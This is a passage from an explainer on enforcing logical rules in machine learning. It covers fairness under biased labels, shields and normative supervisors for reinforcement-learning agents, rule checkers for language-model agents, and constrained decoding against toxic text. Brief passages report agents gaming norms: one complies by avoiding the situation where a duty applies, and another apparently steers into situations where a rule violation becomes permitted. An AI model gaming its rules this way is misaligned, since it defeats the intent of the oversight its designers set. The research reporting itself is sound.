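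Another test fixed the true bias rate at 30% and varied the rate in the program. Accuracy was highest when the two matched. Small errors made little difference, but large ones hurt the results. In the plots by Adriaensen and colleagues, accuracy ranges from about 58% to 70% and disparity from about −0.3 to 0.4. The direction of the error also matters, for reasons the loan example shows.

| Assumed rate of wrongful refusals | Resulting estimate of repayment |
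|---|---|
| 0% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 21% (true rate) | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.90 |
| 36.8% or more | 1.00 |

A bank that underestimates the bias will keep refusing some people who would repay. One that assumes a rate of 40% will treat everyone with these features as certain to repay.

### Students and faces

The second dataset describes 856 students, including whether each passed an exam. Lenders and Calders had earlier primed people to be biased against boys, then asked them to guess the exam results from the students' records. The guesses served as biased labels and the real results as correct ones.

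ProbLog4Fairness had a higher F1 score on the real results than the other fairness methods, and its disparity was close to the true one. But when Adriaensen and colleagues scored the same networks on the biased guesses, the other methods appeared better. An organisation that has only biased records could therefore easily choose the wrong method.

Simpler programs that left out either wrongful passes or all bias towards girls had higher F1 scores than the full program. One likely reason is that only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, too few for a good estimate of how often the annotators wrongly predicted a pass.

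The third dataset, CelebA, contains labelled photographs of celebrities. Annotators had applied the label "mouth slightly open" inconsistently, but a corrected version exists. The errors were related to whether the person was smiling, had high cheekbones or was blurry, so Adriaensen and colleagues treated these attributes like protected groups.

| Training | F1 on corrected labels (approximate) |
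|---|---|
| original labels | 0.86 |
| program for one attribute | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| program for all three attributes | 0.92 |
| corrected labels | 0.95 |

The program recovered about two thirds of the loss, but only when it covered all three attributes. In lending, a program that describes only bias by district would similarly miss bias by gender or age.

On both real datasets, Adriaensen and colleagues estimated the bias rates from the correct labels. The other fairness methods did not have this information, so part of ProbLog4Fairness's advantage may come from the additional data rather than the logic. A more even comparison would give every method the same small sample of correct labels.

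### When a rule about outcomes works better

The main argument for modelling the bias is that a fairness rule can backfire when labels are biased. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which group A's labels are correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. The most accurate classifier with equal true positive rates on the recorded labels has a rate of 50% in both groups. On the correct labels, its rate is 50% for group A and 67% for group B. Without the fairness rule, the best classifier for each group would have a true positive rate of 100%.

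Biased labels can also do more harm than missing data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were changed to negative. Leaving that group out of the training data was then better for equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates.

But an outcome rule can sometimes correct the bias even when its rate is unknown. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that requiring equal opportunity on the biased data can produce the best classifier for the correct data, even if many positive labels in one group were flipped to negative. This works because the remaining positives are a random sample of the deserving people in that group. If the bank wrongly refuses 21% of them at random, a classifier's true positive rate is the same among the other 79% as among all of them.

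The proof requires that the labels are not too noisy and the other group is large. Demographic parity and equalised odds do not work under such broad conditions. In the example from Wang and colleagues, the errors go in both directions, so the recorded positives include people who don't deserve the label, and equal opportunity fails too. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) describes the effect generally by expressing the true positive and true negative rates on biased data as linear combinations of those on the original data.

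A bank that believes its officers' only errors are random refusals of good applicants could therefore use equal opportunity without estimating the error rate. ProbLog4Fairness is more useful when errors occur in both directions or when the features are wrong, provided someone can measure the bias.

### The moral choice moves into the assumptions

Suppose the bank approves 63.2% of applicants with certain features in the poor district and 80% of those with the same features elsewhere. If people in both places are equally likely to repay, and the decisions elsewhere are correct, the bias rate is 21%. If the records are accurate everywhere, the bias rate is zero. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) calls these assumptions "we're all equal" and "what you see is what you get". In its example, members of one group are more likely to be arrested for the same crime,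 so recorded reoffending overstates the group's real reoffending, which nobody can observe directly. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) concludes that any claim of fairness needs assumptions about how people's true attributes relate to the data, because those attributes are unobservable.

Adriaensen and colleagues write that a model trained with their method may produce fairer decisions without anyone having to choose a fairness constraint. But someone still has to choose the bias rate, and in this example the choice between 0% and 21% determines whether the network treats the two districts alike. Kestel and Kern note that there is usually no clear case for one bias model over another, just as there is none for one definition of fairness. They recommend trying several before deploying a system.

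For label and measurement bias, the choice is at least partly a question of fact. Critics can read the 21% in the program, dispute it, and ask the bank to test it on a sample. For historical bias, the program describes what incomes would have been in a world without discrimination, which nobody can measure from a sample.

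## Shields and ethical norms for agents that learn by trial and error

A loan decision is a single output, but a self-driving car makes a series of decisions, and an action that looks harmless can make it impossible to avoid breaking a rule later. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. The agent uses these rewards to learn a policy, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each situation. The goal is to earn the highest total reward.

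An agent may do a lot of damage before it learns to act safely. A shield is a component that blocks unsafe actions or makes the agent less likely to choose them.

### Working out the safe actions in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe the classical version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a hot water tank and tries to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. They write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. For example,

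G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

means that whenever the valve closes, it stays closed for two more seconds.

The shield also needs a model of the tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. A program then computes the safe actions before training starts:

1. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the flows and the agent chooses the valve setting. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
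2. It finds the winning states, from which the agent can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does.
3. In each state, it allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could fill the tank to 100. A filter that checked only the present moment would let the agent open the valve at 94 litres, because neither that level nor an open valve breaks a rule.

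The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. The second version also works for an agent that has finished training.

The guarantee covers both training and use, however the agent learns, provided that four conditions hold. The agent must start in a winning state, and the shield must receive correct readings. The shield must also stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid actions that the shield always replaces. Finally, the model must allow for everything that can happen in the real environment. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, for example, the tank could overflow from 93 litres even with the shield working as designed. The model can still be coarse, and the tank's model leaves out energy use. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside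 of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because nobody can tell which actions are safe without knowing something about their consequences.

In the simulations, shielded agents obeyed the rules, did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. A simulated car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never hit one. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the exact depth and oxygen level from the game's software, a source of perfect information that a real car doesn't have.

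### Weighting actions by how safe they are

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) presents a shield that works with uncertain readings. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a car's policy favours accelerating but there may be an obstacle ahead, the shield makes accelerating less likely and a safer action, such as braking, more likely.

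| Action | Policy | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| brake | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The semantic probabilistic layer does the same calculation with a 0 or 1 in place of the safety probability. In this example, the shield raises the chance of a safe step from 0.50 to 0.77. Always braking would raise it to 0.95, so the constraint is soft. It becomes hard only if every safety probability is 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, as measured by the shield's estimates. But if accelerating and braking each had a safety probability of 0.1, the probabilities would cancel out and the shield would change nothing.

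The safety probabilities come from a program in ProbLog, the language that ProbLog4Fairness uses to describe biased lending. If a neural network assigns probability 0.8 to there being an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, then accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Some risky actions still get through and may earn a high reward, so Yang and colleagues also add semantic loss to the training, which penalizes policies that are unlikely to be safe.

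They tested the method on two grid games, Stars and Pacman, and on a car racing game in which the car must stay off the grass. One comparison agent had no shield, another had a shield that simply rejects unsafe actions, and a third had the same shield but occasionally let any action through. The table shows how the results with the probabilistic shield and penalty differed from those of the comparison agents. Violations include those during training.

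| Compared with | Sensors | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | perfect | −50.2% | +0.5% |
| rejecting shield | perfect | −25.7% | +4.8% |
| no shield | noisy | −51.3% | +4.5% |
| rejecting shield | noisy | −24.5% | +6.5% |
| rejecting shield with random exceptions | noisy | −13.5% | +6.7% |

The agent became safer without losing reward, but it still broke the rules about half as often as an agent with no shield. Yang and colleagues also chose the penalty's weight separately for each game to minimise violations, which probably makes the results look a little better than they should.

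Rejecting shields do worse with noisy sensors because they need yes-or-no readings. A 0.4 probability of fire becomes "no fire", so the shield doesn't account for the risk. In the car racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensors. The sensors showed where the grass was but not how speed and grip would affect the car's path, so the shield misclassified which actions were safe. The probabilistic shield used the same sensors and cut violations by 50.2%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the agent's freedom to take small risks and learn from them.

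### Looking further ahead

A shield that checks only the next step can let an agent enter a state where it can no longer avoid a violation. Yang and colleagues extended their Pacman shield to cover several steps and measured violations and reward on a normalised scale.

| Steps considered | Violations | Reward | Circuit size | Evaluation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 116 | 0.01 s |
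| 2 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1,073 | 0.08 s |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 8,246 | 0.66 s |
| 4 | not tested | not tested | 373,676 | 27.39 s |

Looking ahead made the agent safer and more successful, but the circuit grew too fast to allow looking more than three steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) instead applies the shield to options, which are courses of action that last several steps. This made training safer in LogiCity, a simulated city, with similar task performance.

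Small risks also add up over time, so an independent 1% risk at each step becomes a risk of about 63% over 100 steps. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that standard probabilistic shields do not keep the total risk below a chosen limit. It also proves that no shield can guarantee such a limit while being as permissive as possible, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to accept some unnecessary blocking.

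Other recent work relaxes the need for a known model. The method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a range for each probability that matters to safety and computes a shield that is safe across these ranges. The safety guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The shield becomes less restrictive as the estimates improve.

### Obligations and exceptions in Pac-Man

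Ethical and legal rules have features, such as exceptions and conflicting duties, that a list of unsafe states lacks. Researchers could express these rules as rewards, but *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) warns that designing a reward that balances obligations and permissions has many pitfalls. The paper keeps an agent's norms separate from its task.

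In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) use a normative supervisor to filter the actions of a trained agent. The supervisor uses deontic logic, the logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions. They tested it on Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts. Eating a power pellet temporarily lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, and the "vegetarian" norm forbids eating only the blue one.

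The agent can only move in four directions or stop, so the supervisor needs a second kind of rule that connects these actions to the norm. One such rule is "if a scared ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating a ghost". From this rule and the vegan norm, an automated reasoner concludes that the agent must not move north. The supervisor removes that action, and the policy picks the best remaining action. Engineers can change the norms without retraining the agent.

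The norms are defeasible, meaning they hold unless an exception or a higher-priority rule overrides them. For example, "stop at a red light" could have the exception "a police officer is waving the car through". Engineers can write exceptions for emergencies in this way, but they still need a way to detect the emergency.

Sometimes every action breaks a norm, for example when Pac-Man stands in a corridor between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then scores each action by the number of rules it would comply with minus the number it would violate, and the policy chooses among the highest-scoring actions. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who preferred to break as few commands as possible. A plain count gives every rule the same weight, so one grave breach scores better than two trivial ones, and splitting a rule in two doubles its weight.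 *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor with a reasoner that can weight violations differently, which would let a designer correct both problems.

Neufeld and colleagues ran 1,000 games per setting with two policies. The "hungry" policy had learned to hunt scared ghosts, and the "safe" policy had learned to avoid all ghosts.

| Policy | Norm | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
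|---|---|---|---|---|
| hungry | none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| hungry | vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| hungry | vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| safe | none | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| safe | vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |

The supervisor prevented about 98% of the hungry policy's ghost eating. The score fell because Pac-Man no longer earned points for ghosts, but he won as often as before. But the safe policy did almost as well without a supervisor, so for a norm this simple, suitable training achieves most of the effect. The supervisor's advantages are that it works on a policy that has learned the wrong behavior and that it logs the reason for every violation.

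### When the supervisor and the policy work against each other

Neufeld and colleagues also tried to prevent violations earlier, by forbidding Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets. He then ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of games. The policy did not account for the ban and kept choosing the blocked move, so Pac-Man sometimes stood still until a ghost ate him. When the norm covered the whole area around each power pellet, he could not reach all the food and lost every game. They argue that people sometimes want a norm obeyed even when the agent then fails at its goal, but they also see the result as a reason to teach the agent its norms during training.

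Neufeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they tested exceptions. They added a permission for Pac-Man to eat as many ghosts as he liked once he had broken the vegan norm. He broke the norm in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain vegan norm. The researchers suggest that the agent learned from the rewards for permitted ghosts to get into situations where eating one was unavoidable. This is plausible, but the plain norm was broken in at most 43 games, and the difference between that and 55 is small enough to be chance.

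*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) does use the supervisor during training, but its simpler learning method could not handle the full game, so the tests used a miniature maze with one ghost.

### Conflicting duties

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained neural networks to follow harder norms in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. For each norm, they wrote a temporal-logic formula that describes a violation, and the agent loses points whenever the formula becomes true. The norms therefore act as soft constraints during training. The method penalizes violations instead of rewarding compliance because an agent rewarded for complying can collect points by prolonging the game while the norm does not apply.

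In one test, the vegan norm forbids eating ghosts, but a higher-priority duty requires Pac-Man to eat one before his score reaches 100, so the best he can do is eat exactly one. A further test adds a duty to pause for a turn after eating a ghost.

| Norms | Method | Games in which the duty to eat was broken | Vegan violations per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conflict | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
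| conflict | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |
| conflict and pause | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% |
| conflict and pause | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77.4% |

PPO came close to the ideal, but DQN did not. In about half of its games in the first test, DQN neither ate a ghost nor broke the duty to eat one. This is possible only if the game ended before the score reached 100, the point at which the duty fell due. Like a car that never moves, the agent complied by avoiding the situation in which the rule would have applied.

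Strict priorities between norms cause a similar problem. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues therefore score each trained agent by its reward plus its weighted compliance with each norm. Each step up in priority multiplies a norm's weight by 10, so a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight decline on a major one. In a test with similar norms, a much larger factor hardly improved compliance with the top norm and led to many more violations of the lower one. Weighting lets the car leave the garage, but the designer must decide how many minor violations are equivalent to one serious violation.

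The search for suitable penalties trained 500 agents for each set of norms. The longest training runs took about five hours each, and at that rate one search would take about 2,500 hours on a single processor core.

### Duties that arise from a violation

In philosophy, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only after someone has broken another duty. In a well-known example, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order.

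Pairs of rules such as "never murder" and "if you murder, murder gently" do not work as hard constraints. The first rule already excludes every murder, so the second adds nothing. When breaking the first rule is unavoidable, a classical shield has no safe action to allow.

The normative supervisor uses its score to handle this case. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm that Pac-Man must stand still if he eats a ghost, then replayed one recorded situation in which every option broke the vegan norm. Moving east or west would have broken two norms and stopping only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. This was a single example, but the 2026 experiments tested the pause duty more broadly. Agents trained with PPO broke it only 0.003 times per game, and those trained with DQN never did.

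### Terms that the sensors cannot detect

Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without breaking any norm that the supervisor can recognise. If he and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the ghost becomes scared and he eats it at once. The ghost was not scared when he chose the move, so the rule that connects moving to eating did not apply. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the first paper on the method by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, compares this to an agent acting unethically without being able to recognise it.

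Their remedy was a norm against entering the places where this could happen, which they found from the supervisor's logs. In the first tests, of 100 games each, this norm reduced the number of blue ghosts eaten from one to none. In later tests with 1,000 games, a better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts even without the extra norm, so the experiments do not show how much it helps.

The 2026 agents received correct information from the game about which ghost they had eaten. Neufeld and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption in the real world, but argue that object detection could supply the information and that separating perception from norms lets researchers study one problem at a time. They also warn that a faulty detector would lead to undeserved and missed punishments. Even with correct punishments, agents that played from screen images broke the vegetarian norm about twice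 as often as those given the ghosts' positions (0.10 vs. 0.05 times per game), because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to tell apart. Training from images failed altogether for the conflicting norms.

A blue ghost is still much easier to detect than most of what ethical rules refer to. Enforcing a norm such as "do not deceive" or "respect people's consent" requires a detector for deception or consent, and an error by that detector has the same effect as a misread red light.

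### Little evidence about ethics

All these results on exceptions, conflicts and unavoidable violations come from versions of one arcade game, in which nobody is harmed. Neufeld and colleagues wrote in their first paper that the game offers few opportunities to work with meaningful ethical norms. The experiments show that an agent can follow rules with the logical structure of ethical norms, but they do not test whether the rules are right or whether people would judge the agent better behaved. Neufeld and colleagues say they aim to make an amoral agent act as a moral one might in certain situations, to complement human oversight and regulation.

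Progress toward larger environments has also been modest. The 2026 maze is smaller than the earlier one, with 55 food pellets instead of 97, although the agents received much richer descriptions of it. Agents trained with PPO broke the vegan norm 0.005 times per game, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for two competing methods from 2025. Neufeld and colleagues plan to move on to settings like autonomous driving.

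### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model can send emails, edit files or buy things, so a rule checker can check each action the model chooses before the agent carries it out. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language for writing such rules. People can write the rules by hand or have a program generate them for approval. In *ShieldAgent* (2025), a language model reads an organisation's written policies and translates them into linear temporal logic.

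*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that ShieldAgent uses a language model to judge some of the terms in its rules. This helps with vague terms that no simple program can detect, but a rule is then only as reliable as the model's translation and judgement. FORGE, the system that the paper presents, enforces its rules deterministically and tracks where information came from, even when that information passes between agents. It could therefore stop one agent from emailing a summary that another agent made from a confidential file.

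ShieldAgent and FORGE mostly enforce security and company policies, not ethical norms. They evaluate an action based on what has happened so far, while a classical shield also computes what the action could lead to. Computing this requires a model of the environment, which is easy to write for a water tank but not for the internet.

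## Rules on the text of language models

A rule checker can check an agent's action before the agent carries it out, because the agent has already chosen the whole action. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one and adds it to the text. But most rules apply to the whole text, such as "end with the phrase 'in the park'" or "use no word from this list", so the model has to choose the first token long before anyone can tell whether the finished text will follow the rule.

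### Why nobody can compute the exact probability

Computing semantic loss requires the probability that the output satisfies the rule. For a language model, this means adding up the probabilities of every text that satisfies the rule. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. The circuits that speed up semantic loss rely on repeated subproblems, but in a language model the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the subproblems no longer repeat. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, point out that even the probability of one particular token at one later position is then #P-hard to compute.

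Rejection sampling, the discard-and-retry method that failed on the house-sales data, is one way to avoid the calculation. The texts it keeps have exactly the right probabilities, but if only one text in a million follows the rules, finding one takes about a million attempts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) gives this inefficiency as the reason researchers turned to constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden tokens as the model writes.

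*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how to make a language model's output follow a formal grammar. After each token, a parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens the grammar allows next. The program sets the probability of all the others to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities and lets the model continue. Developers mostly use this method to produce JSON, a format with labelled fields that other software can read.

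### How blocking distorts the output

Suppose a model starts a text with token A with probability 0.9 and with token B with probability 0.1. After A, 1% of the model's continuations satisfy the rule, and after B, 90% do. To find the correct token probabilities under the rule, we multiply each token's probability by the chance that its continuation satisfies the rule, then rescale the results to sum to 1, as the semantic probabilistic layer does for complete assignments.

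| First token | Model | Chance of valid ending | Product | Correct probability | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.1 |

Blocking removes a token only if no valid text can follow it. Both A and B can lead to a valid text, so their probabilities don't change, and the model picks A about ten times as often as it should. After A, it has to finish with one of the few valid endings, to which it assigns low probabilities.

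In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024), a tool that only blocks tokens was required to end a sentence with "in the park" and produced one ending in "an heavily secured.in the park". A ban on an insult would have a similar effect. If a sentence's opening nearly always leads to the insult, the tool would still let the model write that opening and would change only the last word.

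Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, about 90% of its strings did. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. With blocking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the effect for a model that has no preference among the 17 valid strings. The string 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but blocking raises it to 1/2.

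*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) shows that the same problem affects speculative decoding, which speeds up language models by having a small model draft tokens and a large one check them.

### Correcting the probabilities from earlier samples

Blocking does not account for the chance that a valid ending will follow. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality, and their algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from the texts it has already generated. ASAp starts out like ordinary blocking, which in effect assumes that the chance is 1 for every allowed token. After each text, it checks how much probability the blocked tokens had along the way and lowers its estimates accordingly. Once it has produced 00000, for example, it estimates that a first digit of 0 rarely leads to a valid string, and chooses it less often. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge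 to the exact values.

Park and colleagues tested ASAp on 36 problems, mostly writing short programs, with 2,000 samples per problem. On both kinds of programming problem, it came about twice as close to the correct distribution as blocking. The effect on correctness was mixed. On one problem, ASAp found a correct program in 1,588 of the 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for blocking. On another, it did so in only 69, compared with 363, because blocking happened to favour the most likely program. The researchers see no strong overall effect on solving the tasks and name slow convergence as the main limitation. On some problems, the estimates had barely improved after 2,000 samples. A chatbot usually answers a question once, so ASAp would have no earlier samples from which to improve its estimates.

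Later methods are designed to make corrections with less computation. When a forbidden token comes up, blocking goes back one step, while ASAp restarts the text. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) goes back a varying distance, trading some accuracy in the probabilities for speed. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to fit the grammar, so that blocking has less to correct. This improved results by an average of 9.8 points over blocking alone across three tasks and three model sizes, without slowing the model down.

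### A penalty around a sampled text

The pseudo-semantic loss of Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck adapts semantic loss to language models. It approximates the probability that the model's output satisfies a rule, using only texts similar to one that the model has just written.

1. The model writes a text.
2. For each position, the program tries every possible token while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. From the model's probabilities for these variants, it computes how likely each token is, given all the others.
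3. The program treats the positions as independent and uses the rule's circuit to add up the probabilities of all the texts that obey.

For one sampled text y, the loss is

−log Σ ∏ p(y′ᵢ | y₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all texts y′ that satisfy the rule, the product runs over the positions i, and y₋ᵢ is the sampled text without its i-th token.

Suppose the model writes "you are kind" and the rule bans the word "stupid". If "stupid" has a probability of 0.1 in the second position and 0.2 in the third, the estimated probability of obeying the rule is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the loss is 0.33. The sampled text obeys the rule, but the penalty still pushes the model away from nearby texts that break it. This takes a lot of computation, because trying every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 at each position of a 20-token text produces a million variants.

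Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck first tested the penalty on the 12-by-12 Warcraft maps, using a network that writes the route step by step. The penalty raised the network's share of valid routes from 76.6% to 79.0%. A network with independent outputs had reached only 61.2% with semantic loss, so most of the improvement over that network came from writing the route step by step, not the penalty. On Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, the penalty raised the share of correct boards from 22.4% to 28.2%.

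### Banning words and reducing toxicity

In the third test, which concerned safety more directly, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a rule that no word from a list of profanities and slurs may appear. They then had it continue each of almost 100,000 prompts 25 times. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored every continuation for toxicity, which includes insults, sexual content and attacks on people's identity.

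They added the penalty to an existing method that retrains the model on its own non-toxic texts. They also tested each model with a hard ban, which sets the probability of the listed words to zero during writing. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25.

| Model | Without word ban | With word ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.1% | 27.9% |
| Retrained on its own non-toxic texts | 14.1% | 10.7% |
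| Retrained with the penalty as well | 9.8% | 9.2% |

The ban enforces the written rule, but GPT-2 still produced toxic text for more than a quarter of the prompts. A model trained on human writing can be insulting without swearing. For the retrained model, the soft penalty reduced toxicity slightly more than the hard ban, probably because the penalty also changes the text leading up to a banned word, while the ban changes only the word itself.

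Retraining on non-toxic texts, which uses no logical rule, had the largest effect. It also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 25.9 to 28.7. With the penalty, perplexity was 28.1, so the rule did not make predictions any worse.

### A simpler copy that looks ahead

Ctrl-G, the method of Zhang and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged and uses a much simpler model, a hidden Markov model, to estimate the chance that the finished text will follow a rule. The simpler model is trained to imitate text that the language model has written. At each step, it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the current state determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. It would write poorly on its own, but since its future depends only on its current state, a program can work backwards from the end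 of the text and compute exactly how likely the rule is to hold under this model.

The rule takes the form of a finite automaton, a machine that reads a text word by word. For the rule "the phrase 'gets cold' must appear", the automaton needs three states. It starts in the first, moves to the second after "gets", and reaches the third if "cold" follows immediately. The text satisfies the rule if the automaton ends in the third state. Standard algorithms combine such automata with "and", "or" and "not".

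At every step, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the simple model's estimate that the rule will hold if that token comes next. Suppose the estimates for A and B are 0.02 and 0.8 instead of the true 0.01 and 0.9. The products are 0.018 and 0.08, so after normalization A gets a probability of about 0.18. This is twice the correct 0.09 but far below the 0.9 that blocking gives. Such errors affect how natural the text is, but the text still follows the rule, because any token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy gets a probability of exactly zero.

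Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on a model with 7 billion parameters, using a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states. The model continued a story or filled a gap in it, under rules that required certain phrases, a certain length, or both. People who did not know the rules rated the texts from 1 to 5. The last column shows how often a text satisfied the rules and was rated above 3.

| Task and system | Rules satisfied | Average rating | Both |
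|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing, GPT-4 | 57% | 4.40 | 56% |
| Continuing, Ctrl-G | 100% | 4.08 | 92% |
| Filling a gap, GPT-4 | 36% | 3.44 | 24% |
| Filling a gap, Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.67 | 79% |

GPT-4 continued stories better but often broke the rules. It is now an old model, so the size of the difference does not apply to current models. Unlike a prompt, Ctrl-G still guarantees that the text follows the rule. The same hidden Markov model works for every new rule, but each token takes longer to generate as the automaton grows.

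In a small extra test, Zhang and colleagues looked at 293 school maths problems in which the 7-billion-parameter model had not used all the numbers given. When they forced it to mention every number in its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 28.3%. They mention detoxification with a list of bad words only as a possible future use.

### Scores instead of word lists

Two methods from 2025 replace the written rule with a learned score. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) keeps the hidden Markov model but drops the automaton. Each token gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the product of the weights estimates the probability that the whole text is non-toxic. The method learns the weights from GPT-2 texts scored by Perspective API.

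This score is close to a word list that grades how bad each word is. If "idiot" has a weight of 0.2 and the other words have weights near 1, both "you are an idiot" and "you are not an idiot" score about 0.2, because multiplying the weights ignores word order and context. This makes the score less accurate than a neural classifier. Weng and colleagues measured a cross-entropy error against Perspective API of 0.386 for their score and 0.007 for the classifier.

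Even so, TRACE did well on the usual measure, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. This share fell from 25.4% to 1.6% for a larger version of GPT-2, and from 23% to 2% for the newer Gemma-2B. Generating text took only about 10% longer. Retraining GPT-2 on preferences between texts reduced the share to 2.6%, but made the texts less varied. TRACE learned each new attribute in about ten seconds or less. It can also combine attributes by multiplying their scores, for example to produce texts that are political and non-toxic.

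The main weakness of this evidence is that Perspective API both supplied the training labels and scored the results. When Weng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the Gemma texts for non-toxicity on a five-point scale, the rating rose from 4.39 to 4.69. This confirms an improvement, but it looks much smaller on that scale. Word weights can also lead to irrelevant answers. In a role-playing test, the model was steered to answer as Thor and responded to a question about freedom with remarks about Loki and Odin.

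*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) presents SConE, a method that uses a neural network to classify whole sentences. The classifier can detect a tone that no single word conveys, as in "he's got some attitude!"

1. For each likely next token, a helper model drafts a rough continuation.
2. The classifier scores the draft, and its gradient shows how the score would change if the words changed slightly.
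3. From the score and the gradient, the program estimates the average score of all texts similar to the draft.
4. It multiplies the token's probability by this estimate and rescales.

They tested SConE on a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, using 400 prompts and ten continuations of each.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 37.25% | 12.2 |
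| Best of several texts, by classifier score | 2.75% | 15.5 |
| SConE | 0.25% | 14.9 |

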